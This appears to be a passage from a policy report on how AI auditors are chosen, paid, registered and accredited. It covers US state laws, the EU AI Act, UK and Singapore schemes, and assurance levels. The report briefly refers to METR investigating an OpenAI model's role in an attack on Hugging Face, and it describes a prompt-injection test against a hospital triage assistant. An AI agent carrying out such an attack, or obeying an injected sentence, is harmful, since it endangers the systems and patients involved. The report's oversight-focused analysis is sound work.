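Still, OpenAI invited METR back twice and gave it more data when METR pointed out gaps. METR checked for itself whether these records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action behind each one. It concluded that its records covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors could copy this check, which requires nothing from the company beyond the original data.

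OpenAI also chose its other outside reviewers. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says it brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, and other advisers to validate its main findings. A commenter on the online version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter proposed a law requiring developers to accept independent investigations of serious incidents and give investigators the kind of access that American transport investigators have after a crash.

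### Taking the appointment away from the developer

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to fund the system. They could not then shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors would not lose work for reporting bad news, as long as that body did not punish them for it.

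The main weakness of a voluntary clearinghouse is that developers could stay out. Audits were compulsory in Gujarat, and a plant that failed to submit one could lose its water and electricity. Even so, about three in ten plants in the experiment submitted no report in a given year. Some may have been exempt, but the dirtiest plants probably had the most reason not to report. A clearinghouse might similarly attract mostly careful developers, unless buyers or insurers refused to deal with the others.

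Random assignment also becomes harder when auditors have different skills, because the clearinghouse would first have to find the firms qualified for each job. If only two qualify and one has a conflict of interest, only one firm is left to choose. The clearinghouse would also be a single target for political pressure, and its own proponents warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

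### Changing who pays

Pooling fees can separate payment from appointment without a new agency, because a trade body or regulator could collect the money and pay the auditors at a set rate. Audits are likely to cost more than they do today if some current ones are superficial. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was almost twice the old price. If six developers each need a $3 million audit, and a second team repeats a fifth of the work at the same rate, the total is $21.6 million, or $3.6 million each. Small developers would object to paying equal shares, and if fees rose with revenue, the largest developers might demand more influence over the pool.

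A cheaper change is to make clients pay before they know the result. Duflo and colleagues note that a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies required payment in advance. This stops a client from withholding the fee after a bad report, but the client can still hire a different auditor next time.

Insurers could also choose and pay the auditor. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants to know about faults before it sets the premium, so it has little reason to want a flattering report. It would probably pass the cost of the audit on to the developer through the premium. The main objection is that an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. If an audit would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, it would be worth $100 million to society on average, but only $1 million to an insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million.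 That insurer would not buy the audit for $2 million. Insurers can also exclude AI from their policies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to decide quickly which exclusions they will allow.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation limits how long an auditor can depend on one client. When Congress debated the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not require it. Each new auditor has to learn the company's systems. If this takes a month, annual rotation takes up a month of work every year, while rotation every four years takes up about a week a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where auditors have a lot to learn about each client, as in financial auditing.

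Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation does little by itself. The state already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common. A firm that has to leave one client still wants to be hired by others, who may prefer lenient auditors. Rotating individual staff may be a cheaper option for AI auditors, since Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported fewer violations when they included a member of the previous team. The firm would keep its knowledge of the client, but it would still have a reason to please the client.

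*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between developers and auditors. These periods prevent an evaluator from going easy on a company that might hire them next month, and a former employee from assessing the work of old colleagues. They also reduce the supply of experts. If 40 of 100 qualified people have left a developer in the past two years, a two-year ban on all auditing would exclude those 40. Banning them only from auditing their former employer would reduce the supply much less. Neither version would address the family ties that Curi described at METR, which an auditor could only disclose or manage by taking the person off the case.

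### An auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Until this body exists, the paper recommends that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of how good AI audits are. The paper's many co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI. These organisations might gain business from such a system but would also have to submit to its inspections.

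Developers could keep choosing their auditors under this arrangement, which makes it easier to introduce than a clearinghouse. But the inspecting body would need staff as skilled as the auditors it inspects, and the field already has too few such people. It would also need access to developers' secrets, so more people could leak them. If it examined only the auditors' files, it could miss poor audits that were well documented.

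The results from Gujarat are a reason to repeat some of the auditor's tests. If an auditor misreported 10% of its results and inspectors repeated 20 of its tests, chosen at random, they would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one false result. Since competent AI evaluators can get different scores with different settings, the inspectors should use the auditor's settings and examine its logs before accusing it of dishonesty. A single unexplained difference in scores may be an honest mistake, but repeated differences in the client's favour would justify an investigation.

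Repeating a test also requires the original model. Gujarat's back-checkers usually returned within a couple of weeks, because a factory's pollution changes over time. METR could not question the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. An auditor of auditors would need the power to make developers keep a usable copy of each audited model until the re-checking period ends.

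## How regulators decide who may audit AI

A government that requires an AI audit must also decide who may carry it out. Some laws only require the audited company to hire someone competent. Others require auditors to join a public register, apply to the state for designation, or pass an assessment by an accreditor. The table starts with the rules that require the least vetting of auditors.

| Law | What the auditor has to show | Who checks before the audit | Start date |
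|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Impartiality and no stake in the tool | Only the client | City began enforcement in July 2023 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Competence and no financial interest in the developer | Only the developer | Yearly audits from January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Its services, credentials and written procedures | A state agency collects and publishes the information | Register and ban on unregistered auditors by January 1, 2029 |
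| California SB 813 | Expertise, methods and independence | A state agency | Criteria due by January 1, 2028, with no date for the first designation |
| EU AI Act, for some biometric systems | Competence, independence, staff and procedures | A national authority, often relying on an accreditor | December 2, 2027 |

### A general demand for expertise

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The city's rules require the auditor to be capable of objective and impartial judgment. They exclude anyone who helped develop or use the tool, or who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. They do not require any qualification, experience or registration.

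The law did create a market for audits. A California legislative analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives it much of the credit for the AI auditing firms that now exist. But few employers seem to have published an audit. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers, and found that 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the notice the law requires for job applicants. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools, and outsiders cannot see how they decided.

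Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for fair hiring. The ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 42 ÷ 50, or 0.84. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law did not cover it.

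In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. This difference suggests that the city probably would not have noticed if the law's loose definition of an auditor had led to bad audits. Neither review tested the auditors' skill, so they do not show that it did.

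Illinois applies a similar approach to much more powerful systems. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, after the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It requires a yearly independent audit, which has no equivalent in the California and New York laws on frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

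The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the auditor's qualifications in part of one sentence. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including "experience employing or contracting with individuals who possess technical expertise" in the safety of frontier models. Read literally, the second phrase requires the firm to have hired such experts before, but not to use them on this audit. The general competence requirement probably fills that gap, but the Act does not explain how a firm demonstrates competence or to whom.

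This wording improved on the original bill. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said he saw nothing in that version to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Lawmakers then added the requirements for auditors. TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards or certifications. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Financial auditors can look these up, but nobody has written an equivalent set for the safety of frontier models.

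No official approves the auditor in advance. The developer chooses a firm, and the state receives a report after the audit. If the attorney general thinks the auditor was incompetent, the remedy is to sue the developer for failing to obtain the audit the Act requires. The Act sets a maximum penalty for the developer of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but no penalty for the auditor. A thorough audit of a frontier developer could cost more than the penalty for a first violation, although a developer that skipped it would also suffer bad publicity.

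The Act's rules on independence are clearer. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. The report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. But the Act does not expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design, or an individual from auditing a former employer.

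The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This is an advantage over METR's voluntary arrangement with OpenAI, in which the company decided what to share. In return, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and removing documents. These limits protect trade secrets but make it harder for anyone to re-check the auditor's work.

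The state may not see the full report either. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Act lets the developer make redactions even when these officials request access to the report, for example to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. A regulator that has not approved the auditor may therefore have to judge the audit from an incomplete report.

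The auditor mostly examines whether the developer has followed the Act. The developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it and comply with it, but it sets its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous. An excellent auditor could therefore correctly report that a developer complied with a weak framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which may expose some of the weaknesses, but the Act does not require the auditor to test the models.

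Developers have some reason to prefer an auditor who finds little. The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from another law firm (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement begins. This is sensible because it gives them time to fix problems. But the Act does not require developers to publish trial audits, so a developer could try several firms privately and then hire the most lenient one for the official audit.

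### A public register

California's AB 1405, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, requires auditors to register with the state before they offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Such an audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2029, and the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public register by then.

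An auditor that registers must give the agency:

- its name and contact details, and a description of its services in up to 500 words;
- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds;
- its standard operating procedure, which must name the standards it uses and explain the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

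The agency publishes this information, but the law does not require it to test whether the methods work. A firm with poor methods can join if it describes them and pays the fee. When the register opens, a layperson will therefore learn almost nothing about a firm's competence from its membership. In the earlier example of 200 firms, half of them competent, a register that admits everyone leaves a layperson 50% confident that any given member is competent. If the agency later removed 20 incompetent firms and no competent ones, that confidence would rise only to about 56%.

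The law relies more on rules of conduct than on entry requirements. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any control that it materially designed or operated for the client. It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The team must collectively have the skills for the job. The report must disclose anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the auditor's access. This disclosure would help a hospital avoid mistaking a partial audit of its triage assistant for a complete one.

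Lawmakers weakened one of these rules before they passed the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply to the developer as soon as it ends.

The agency may investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing a firm, it must give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The system depends on someone noticing a bad audit, and the client may be reluctant to report it. Employees of the auditing firm may know more, and the law protects those who report violations.

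The law lets licensed accountants follow their professional standards instead of its own rules on reports and independence, and complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy. This avoids some duplication, because accountants already have detailed rules on conflicts of interest and can lose their licences. But an accountancy licence is poor evidence that someone can assess an AI model. The board opposed the bill in 2025, warning of inconsistent audits and overlapping oversight.

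The register could also be expensive. The agency estimated it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover all of that and 100 firms registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could pass this on to clients, but a small non-profit with better technical staff might have to leave the market. The legislature could avoid this by paying part of the cost, since the law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but does not require them to cover all of it.

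### The dispute over credibility

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the state was registering auditors too early. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written account of a July 2025 hearing, reports that the Chamber's representative said no objective standards existed for judging auditors' quality. The representative also said that a register without clear standards would encourage questionable audits and create distrust. The Chamber and its allies also complained that the bill set no meaningful professional requirements.

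The bill's supporters replied that it did not require anyone to have an audit and only made auditors accountable. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared registered AI auditors to financial auditors and called the bill a good first step. The legislature's staff added that developers' tests of their own systems are just as unregulated, and that auditors could adapt methods from other safety-critical fields while AI standards develop. Oakland Privacy, another supporter, argued more modestly that a register would help businesses find auditors and compare their qualifications in one place (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025).

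Lawmakers addressed part of the objection by adding the rules of conduct and requiring auditors to explain the basis for claims about their methods. The state must also publish a prominent statement that registration is not an endorsement. That statement appears on the agency's website, but auditors must display their registration numbers on all advertising for covered audits, so a buyer who sees only the advertisement will see an official number without the warning. The agency could try to fix this by using its power to make regulations to require the warning beside the number.

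The Chamber's argument is stronger against treating the register as a mark of quality than against having a register at all. A list of auditors makes it possible to link complaints to particular firms and build up track records. Waiting for mature standards would also delay the experience from which standards usually develop. A sensible buyer would see a lack of registration as a reason to reject an auditor, but would need other reasons to hire a registered one.

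### Designation on application

California's SB 813, signed on the same day as AB 1405, goes further by letting the Government Operations Agency designate particular auditors as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors are called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or terminating a designation.

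Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and provide documents that let the agency verify their claims. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results.

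The ban on conditional fees removes only the most direct incentive for leniency. A developer that disliked one report could still hire a different IVO the following year, as a factory in Gujarat could with its auditor. It could also use no IVO, because SB 813 does not require developers to hire one or have an audit. An IVO known for strictness might therefore get little work, unless buyers, insurers or later laws gave developers a reason to use it.

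The 2025 version of the bill would have given developers a stronger reason to seek certification, because it offered them a presumption against liability if a designated private body had certified their models. By July 2026, the bill instead proposed a state commission that would write minimum compliance standards and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The same analysis described IVOs as, in effect, "super-auditors" who would judge whether a system went well beyond what the law required. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and its standards but kept the designation, so California will approve expert auditors without first setting its own standards for what they should find.

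The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, objected to the result in a letter the next day. It pointed out that the bill does not require minimum experience, accreditation, a record of similar work or independent validation of the applicant's methods. It also argued that state designation gives an organisation credibility with customers, courts and the public, so the state should grant it only after rigorous and consistent tests. This is a stronger form of the Chamber's objection, because designation implies that the state has judged the auditor's ability.

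The group's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which could face these audits. It would prefer companies to assess their own risks, which would again leave outsiders relying on the developers' judgment. Still, its list of missing requirements is a useful guide for the agency, which has a year to fill most of the gaps through its criteria. For example, the agency could require applicants to find flaws planted in secret test models, or ask accreditors to watch applicants at work. It could also limit each designation to particular risks.

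The agency must convene working groups to help it write the criteria, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what an auditor would need to examine, and using competitors makes it less likely that one company will shape the rules to suit itself. But all developers may share an interest in easy audits, and including several of them does not guard against that. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, so outsiders will have some chance to see what the companies asked for.

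SB 813 also requires each IVO to report annually on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. It does not require IVOs to publish how often they missed a flaw, and it does not provide for anyone to repeat a sample of their work. The agency can suspend or terminate a designation for incompetence, but it will first need a way to detect it.

### Audits begin before the register opens

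Illinois requires developers to start hiring auditors on January 1, 2028, a year before California has to open its register. California's criteria for IVOs are due the day the Illinois requirement begins, but the agency will still need time to receive and judge applications. Developers may therefore have no official list of auditors to choose from for the first round of Illinois audits, and the public may have no list to check those choices against. The gap is longer for signatories of the White House accord, who agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026.

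Illinois does not require developers to rotate auditors, so a developer could choose a firm in 2026, keep it for the Illinois audit in 2028, and still be using it when the register opens in 2029. By then, each side will know the other's staff and systems, and changing auditors will be expensive. Developers could therefore make their most important choices before the rules on who may audit are in place, although a firm that could not meet California's rules would have to stop offering audits covered by California law.

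The laws also do not refer to each other. Illinois does not require its auditors to register in California or become IVOs, and California's register covers only audits of compliance with California law. One audit may still serve both purposes, because both states require frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The auditor could then face a conflict over its records, because California requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, while Illinois lets developers forbid auditors to keep or copy materials. A developer and its auditor could resolve this by storing the evidence on the developer's premises under an agreement that guarantees later access.

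California may soon require AI audits, which are now voluntary. Its legislature has considered several bills that would make them compulsory, though none had become law, according to the staff analysis of AB 1405. MLex (2026) quoted Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who called the two new laws a signal of what was coming and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Setting up the approval system before requiring audits would be better than doing the reverse, as Illinois did.

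Federal law could change these arrangements. Illinois will let developers comply with a designated federal law or guidance document instead of its own Act, but only if the federal rules require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. Anthropic has proposed that federal regulation require developers to use a "qualified independent evaluator" who has access to unredacted risk reports and the most capable models, and broad freedom to publish criticism. These terms would address much of what limited METR's investigation, but someone would still have to decide which evaluators are qualified.

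### Designation and accreditation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies, the same kind of organisation that approved PIP's breast implants. A firm that wants to become one applies to an authority in its own member state and lists the assessments and types of AI system it wants to cover. It submits a certificate from the national accreditor as evidence of competence or, if it has none, other documents proving that it meets the Act's requirements.

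The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object within two weeks if the application rests on accreditation, or within two months if it rests on other evidence. The authority continues to supervise the body after designation and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation if the body no longer meets the requirements.

A notified body must be independent of the companies it assesses and may not give them advice that would compromise this independence. It needs liability insurance, documented procedures and enough staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI. It must also be competent to judge any work it subcontracts. These rules require much more thorough vetting of a firm before it starts work than Illinois law does. But the manufacturer normally chooses and pays its notified body, as PIP did.

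The Act gives the AI assessor stronger tools than TÜV Rheinland used at PIP. The notified body can examine the developer's training and test data. If it is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out its own where appropriate. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model. These powers would help an assessor find a substituted or badly tested model, but only if it uses them diligently.

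Few AI systems will need assessment by a notified body. The Act classes many uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring tools and programs that help emergency services set priorities, but the developers of most of these systems assess their own compliance. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, and even their developers can avoid a notified body if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards. For AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, a notified body assesses the AI as part of that approval. The hospital's triage assistant would probably belong to this group.

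At least one firm, BSI, has begun preparing for the work by obtaining temporary accreditation to assess biometric systems. Accreditation alone does not make a firm a notified body, because a member state still has to designate it. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as biometrics and hiring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

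Auditors of the most capable general-purpose models face a lighter test. Developers of these models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which generally calls for independent external evaluators. A qualified evaluator needs significant expertise in the particular risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential information. No authority designates these evaluators, so the developer initially decides whether one qualifies.

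The code's definition is better than the Illinois one in that it ties expertise to the risk under examination. A specialist in cyberattacks would not qualify to assess biological weapons just by having worked on frontier models. But a developer can proceed without an outside evaluator if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and cannot find a qualified one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. This exception is reasonable while experts are scarce, but it gives a developer that dislikes scrutiny a reason to set its requirements for evaluators too high.

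The EU applies its strictest test to the notified bodies that assess a few biometric systems, and a much looser one to the evaluators of general-purpose models that could contribute to catastrophes. This is probably because notified bodies assess products against detailed standards, and general-purpose models do not yet have standards that detailed.

### Whom or what to approve

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared the options of approving people, methods or firms. It covered a market of more than 524 companies that offered AI assurance, a broad term that includes audits and evaluations. It found that the quality of their services was unclear, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance.

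| Option | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | Shows clients that a firm's staff have suitable skills | Needs training courses and an agreed list of skills |
| Certify assurance processes | Makes services more consistent and easier to compare | Slow and costly, and may freeze methods that are still changing |
| Accredit firms | Gives firms a recognised mark of competence | Firms offer very different services, and few standards exist to assess them against |

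The government preferred to start with professionals. It argued that the market was too young for the other two options to work well, and that certifying a process could wrongly suggest that experts agreed on a method. Many assurance firms also combine several processes for each client, so a certificate for one process might provide little information about the whole job. The government pointed to cybersecurity, where certifying a product under one international scheme took six months to a year on average and cost more than many firms would pay.

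Certifying individual auditors also gives them a reason to resist an employer who wants to please a client, an advantage the roadmap does not discuss. Auditors keep a personal licence when they change jobs and can lose it for signing a false report. This works only if the professional body investigates complaints and expels people. A certificate that anyone can buy after a short online exam would not have the same effect. Certification also would not give auditors access to the evidence, or stop a firm from assigning its certified staff to sales while juniors did the audits.

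The government did not want to create a regulated profession at once, so it planned to start with a consortium. In its first year, the consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, list the skills that AI assurance requires, and map the information that auditors need from clients. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps beginning with auditors, but the roadmap set no date. Research for the government had found that firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive or lack practical value. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications to open in spring 2026.

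Accreditation has since advanced where a suitable standard existed. When the government published the roadmap, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems, and by March 2026 it had accredited BSI for this work. This supports the government's view that accreditation depends on having a standard to assess firms against. BSI's accreditation does not yet help a regulator that needs someone to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

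## How buyers can choose an AI evaluator

A buyer can choose any evaluator without waiting for a government to decide who may audit AI, and it can refuse the product if it is not satisfied with the results. How much the buyer learns depends largely on who commissioned the evaluation.

A hospital that hires its own evaluator for the triage assistant chooses the questions and receives the whole report, including anything the vendor would have preferred to leave out. It still needs the vendor to give the evaluator access, and the best time to ask is before signing the purchase contract, when the vendor can still lose the sale.

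A hospital that receives a report the vendor commissioned cannot change the questions, but it can ask for the full report instead of the summary and ask the evaluator whether the vendor removed anything. It can also check the main result by running the assistant on its own past cases. Suppose the report puts the assistant's accuracy at 96%. If that figure holds for the hospital, it should expect about 12 errors in 300 cases, and the chance of 22 or more is less than 1%. A result that bad could mean that the evaluator was careless, or only that this hospital's patients are harder to rank, but either way the hospital should not rely on the 96%.

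Whichever position it is in, a buyer would like somebody competent to have vetted the evaluator already. Several organisations began offering this in 2026.

### Singapore's accredited testers

The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the Singaporean government agency IMDA, accredits firms that test generative AI applications. It announced the scheme in May 2026. On October 14, IMDA named the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, as Chee reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026).

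*AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes the AI Verify Foundation's criteria for accrediting testing firms. The foundation compares each testing service a firm claims to offer with published guidelines, such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications based on language models. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity. The firm must commit to doing business in Singapore, which is not evidence of skill. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, which is sensible because methods in the field change quickly.

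The foundation warns buyers that an assessment does not cover emergent risks, differences in how a customer deploys the system, problems in its connections to other software, or later updates. These are large gaps for a hospital, because the triage assistant has to read records from the hospital's own systems. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, also said that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). A buyer should therefore ask which of the firm's services the foundation checked.

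The published criteria include no rule on conflicts of interest and no test with known answers. The foundation charges no fees, so it loses no income when it rejects a firm. But it wants to build a testing industry and offers to introduce accredited firms to customers. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* named six organisations that had shown interest by May, and five of them are now accredited. The sixth, Asenion, may not have applied. A buyer cannot tell how strict the scheme is without knowing how many applicants the foundation turned down.

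### CREST's accreditation for security testing

CREST, a non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms around the world, opened its Security Testing of AI accreditation in August 2026. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reported that CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, its staff's competence, its methods and tools, and the evidence for its conclusions. The firm must also hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a client's systems with permission, or apply for both at once.

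The standard covers the whole system around a model, including its data sources, its instructions and any software that acts on its output. An accredited tester might type a sentence into the hospital's online check-in form to see whether it makes the triage assistant put that patient first. This is useful, but an assistant could pass every test like this and still mistake heart attacks for indigestion.

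CREST has another accreditation with a confusingly similar name, for firms that use AI in their own penetration testing. Simpson (2026) announced it for CREST in July, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to receive it. This accreditation is evidence that a firm uses AI responsibly, but not that the firm can test a client's AI. A buyer who sees "CREST" and "AI" on a firm's website needs to find out which accreditation the firm holds.

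CREST depends on income from the firms it judges. CREST's *Annual membership options and fee structures* lists a £500 application fee for the AI testing accreditation and annual membership fees of £7,500 to £26,500. A small firm that joined to obtain both this accreditation and the one for penetration testing would pay at least £11,000 in its first year. If a firm fails, CREST keeps the application fee but could lose the much larger membership fee. The fees do not show that CREST is lenient, because it also has a reputation to protect among buyers.

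### SOC 2 combined with AIUC-1

The accountants' body AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint offering on October 19, 2026, that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. They described it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The SOC 2 part covers a company's controls, such as who can see customers' data, and AIUC-1 adds tests of how the agent behaves.

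CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. Quarterly retesting is probably the certification's main advantage, since a vendor may update an agent many times in a year. But few or none of the scenarios could be about emergency medicine. The hospital should ask how many concerned triage, how many of those the assistant failed, and which version of the assistant the latest tests covered.

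The requirements are also changing. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that assesses companies against it. The AICPA is consulting on new SOC 2 criteria until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Two vendors with the same certificates may therefore have met different requirements, so a buyer comparing them should check the certificates' dates.

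AIUC has a direct commercial interest in the standard. It says in a KPMG announcement that it provides certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. The assessors have interests too. Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had become fully accredited to assess companies for AIUC-1, and it also sells SOC 2 work, ISO/IEC 42001 certification and penetration testing. Using one firm for everything saves a vendor from explaining its systems several times, but it also gives that firm more business to lose if the vendor leaves.

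### How much an audit assumes about honesty

Accreditation tells a buyer about the evaluator, but even a good evaluator may have done only a shallow audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support. The levels were designed for developers of the most capable models, but the questions behind them are useful to any buyer. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates.

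| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor assumes about the company | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Spends a few weeks to a few months testing one system, mostly from outside | Its statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, interviewing staff and reading internal records | It is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the areas sampled are typical | $1 million or more |
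| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | It may cut corners or hide things, but it has not compromised the monitoring or corrupted every auditor | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Checks continuously, down to the computer chips, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | It may use great resources and skill to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

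An assurance level measures confidence in an audit's conclusion rather than safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Good news is also weaker evidence at a low level. An AAL-1 auditor might truthfully report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can help with new kinds of cyberattack. This would not rule out an ability that takes more skilful prompting to reveal, or a more dangerous model that the company never mentioned.

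An AAL-2 auditor would catch more, including a company that publishes only its best test results. The auditor also checks that the model it examines is the one customers use, which would expose a simple substitution like the one at PIP, the breast implant manufacturer. But a company that set out to deceive the auditor could still hide problems in areas that were not sampled.

*Frontier AI Auditing* judged in January 2026 that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For AAL-3, an auditor would need a reliable account of all the computing power a developer uses, to show that the developer had not secretly trained a large model. AAL-4 would also require hardware that can prove what it has run and logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The paper suggested that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments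 began soon. It recommended AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. If a vendor advertises an AAL-3 audit today, a buyer should ask how the auditor overcame these obstacles.

A hospital can require the evaluator to list every claim it accepted from the vendor without checking. If the list includes "the vendor did not train the assistant on our test cases", the hospital will know that the accuracy figure depends on the vendor's word.

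### Accredited assessors in government purchasing

The US government already relies on outside assessors when it buys technology. Under FedRAMP, its security programme for cloud services, cloud companies have traditionally hired accredited assessors to examine their security controls. A federal agency uses the assessor's report to decide whether to authorise the service, and other agencies can reuse the evidence. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) similarly requires many contractors that handle sensitive information to have an authorised assessor check that they meet 110 security requirements. An assessor may not certify a company that it helped prepare for the assessment.

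These programmes save each agency or purchasing officer from having to choose an expert, but they can be expensive. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2024 that estimated costs of a FedRAMP authorisation ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, and it reported complaints about slow responses during the process. When the Pentagon issued its CMMC rule the same year, it estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small contractor about $105,000 every three years. A small AI vendor might give up a government contract rather than pay that much.

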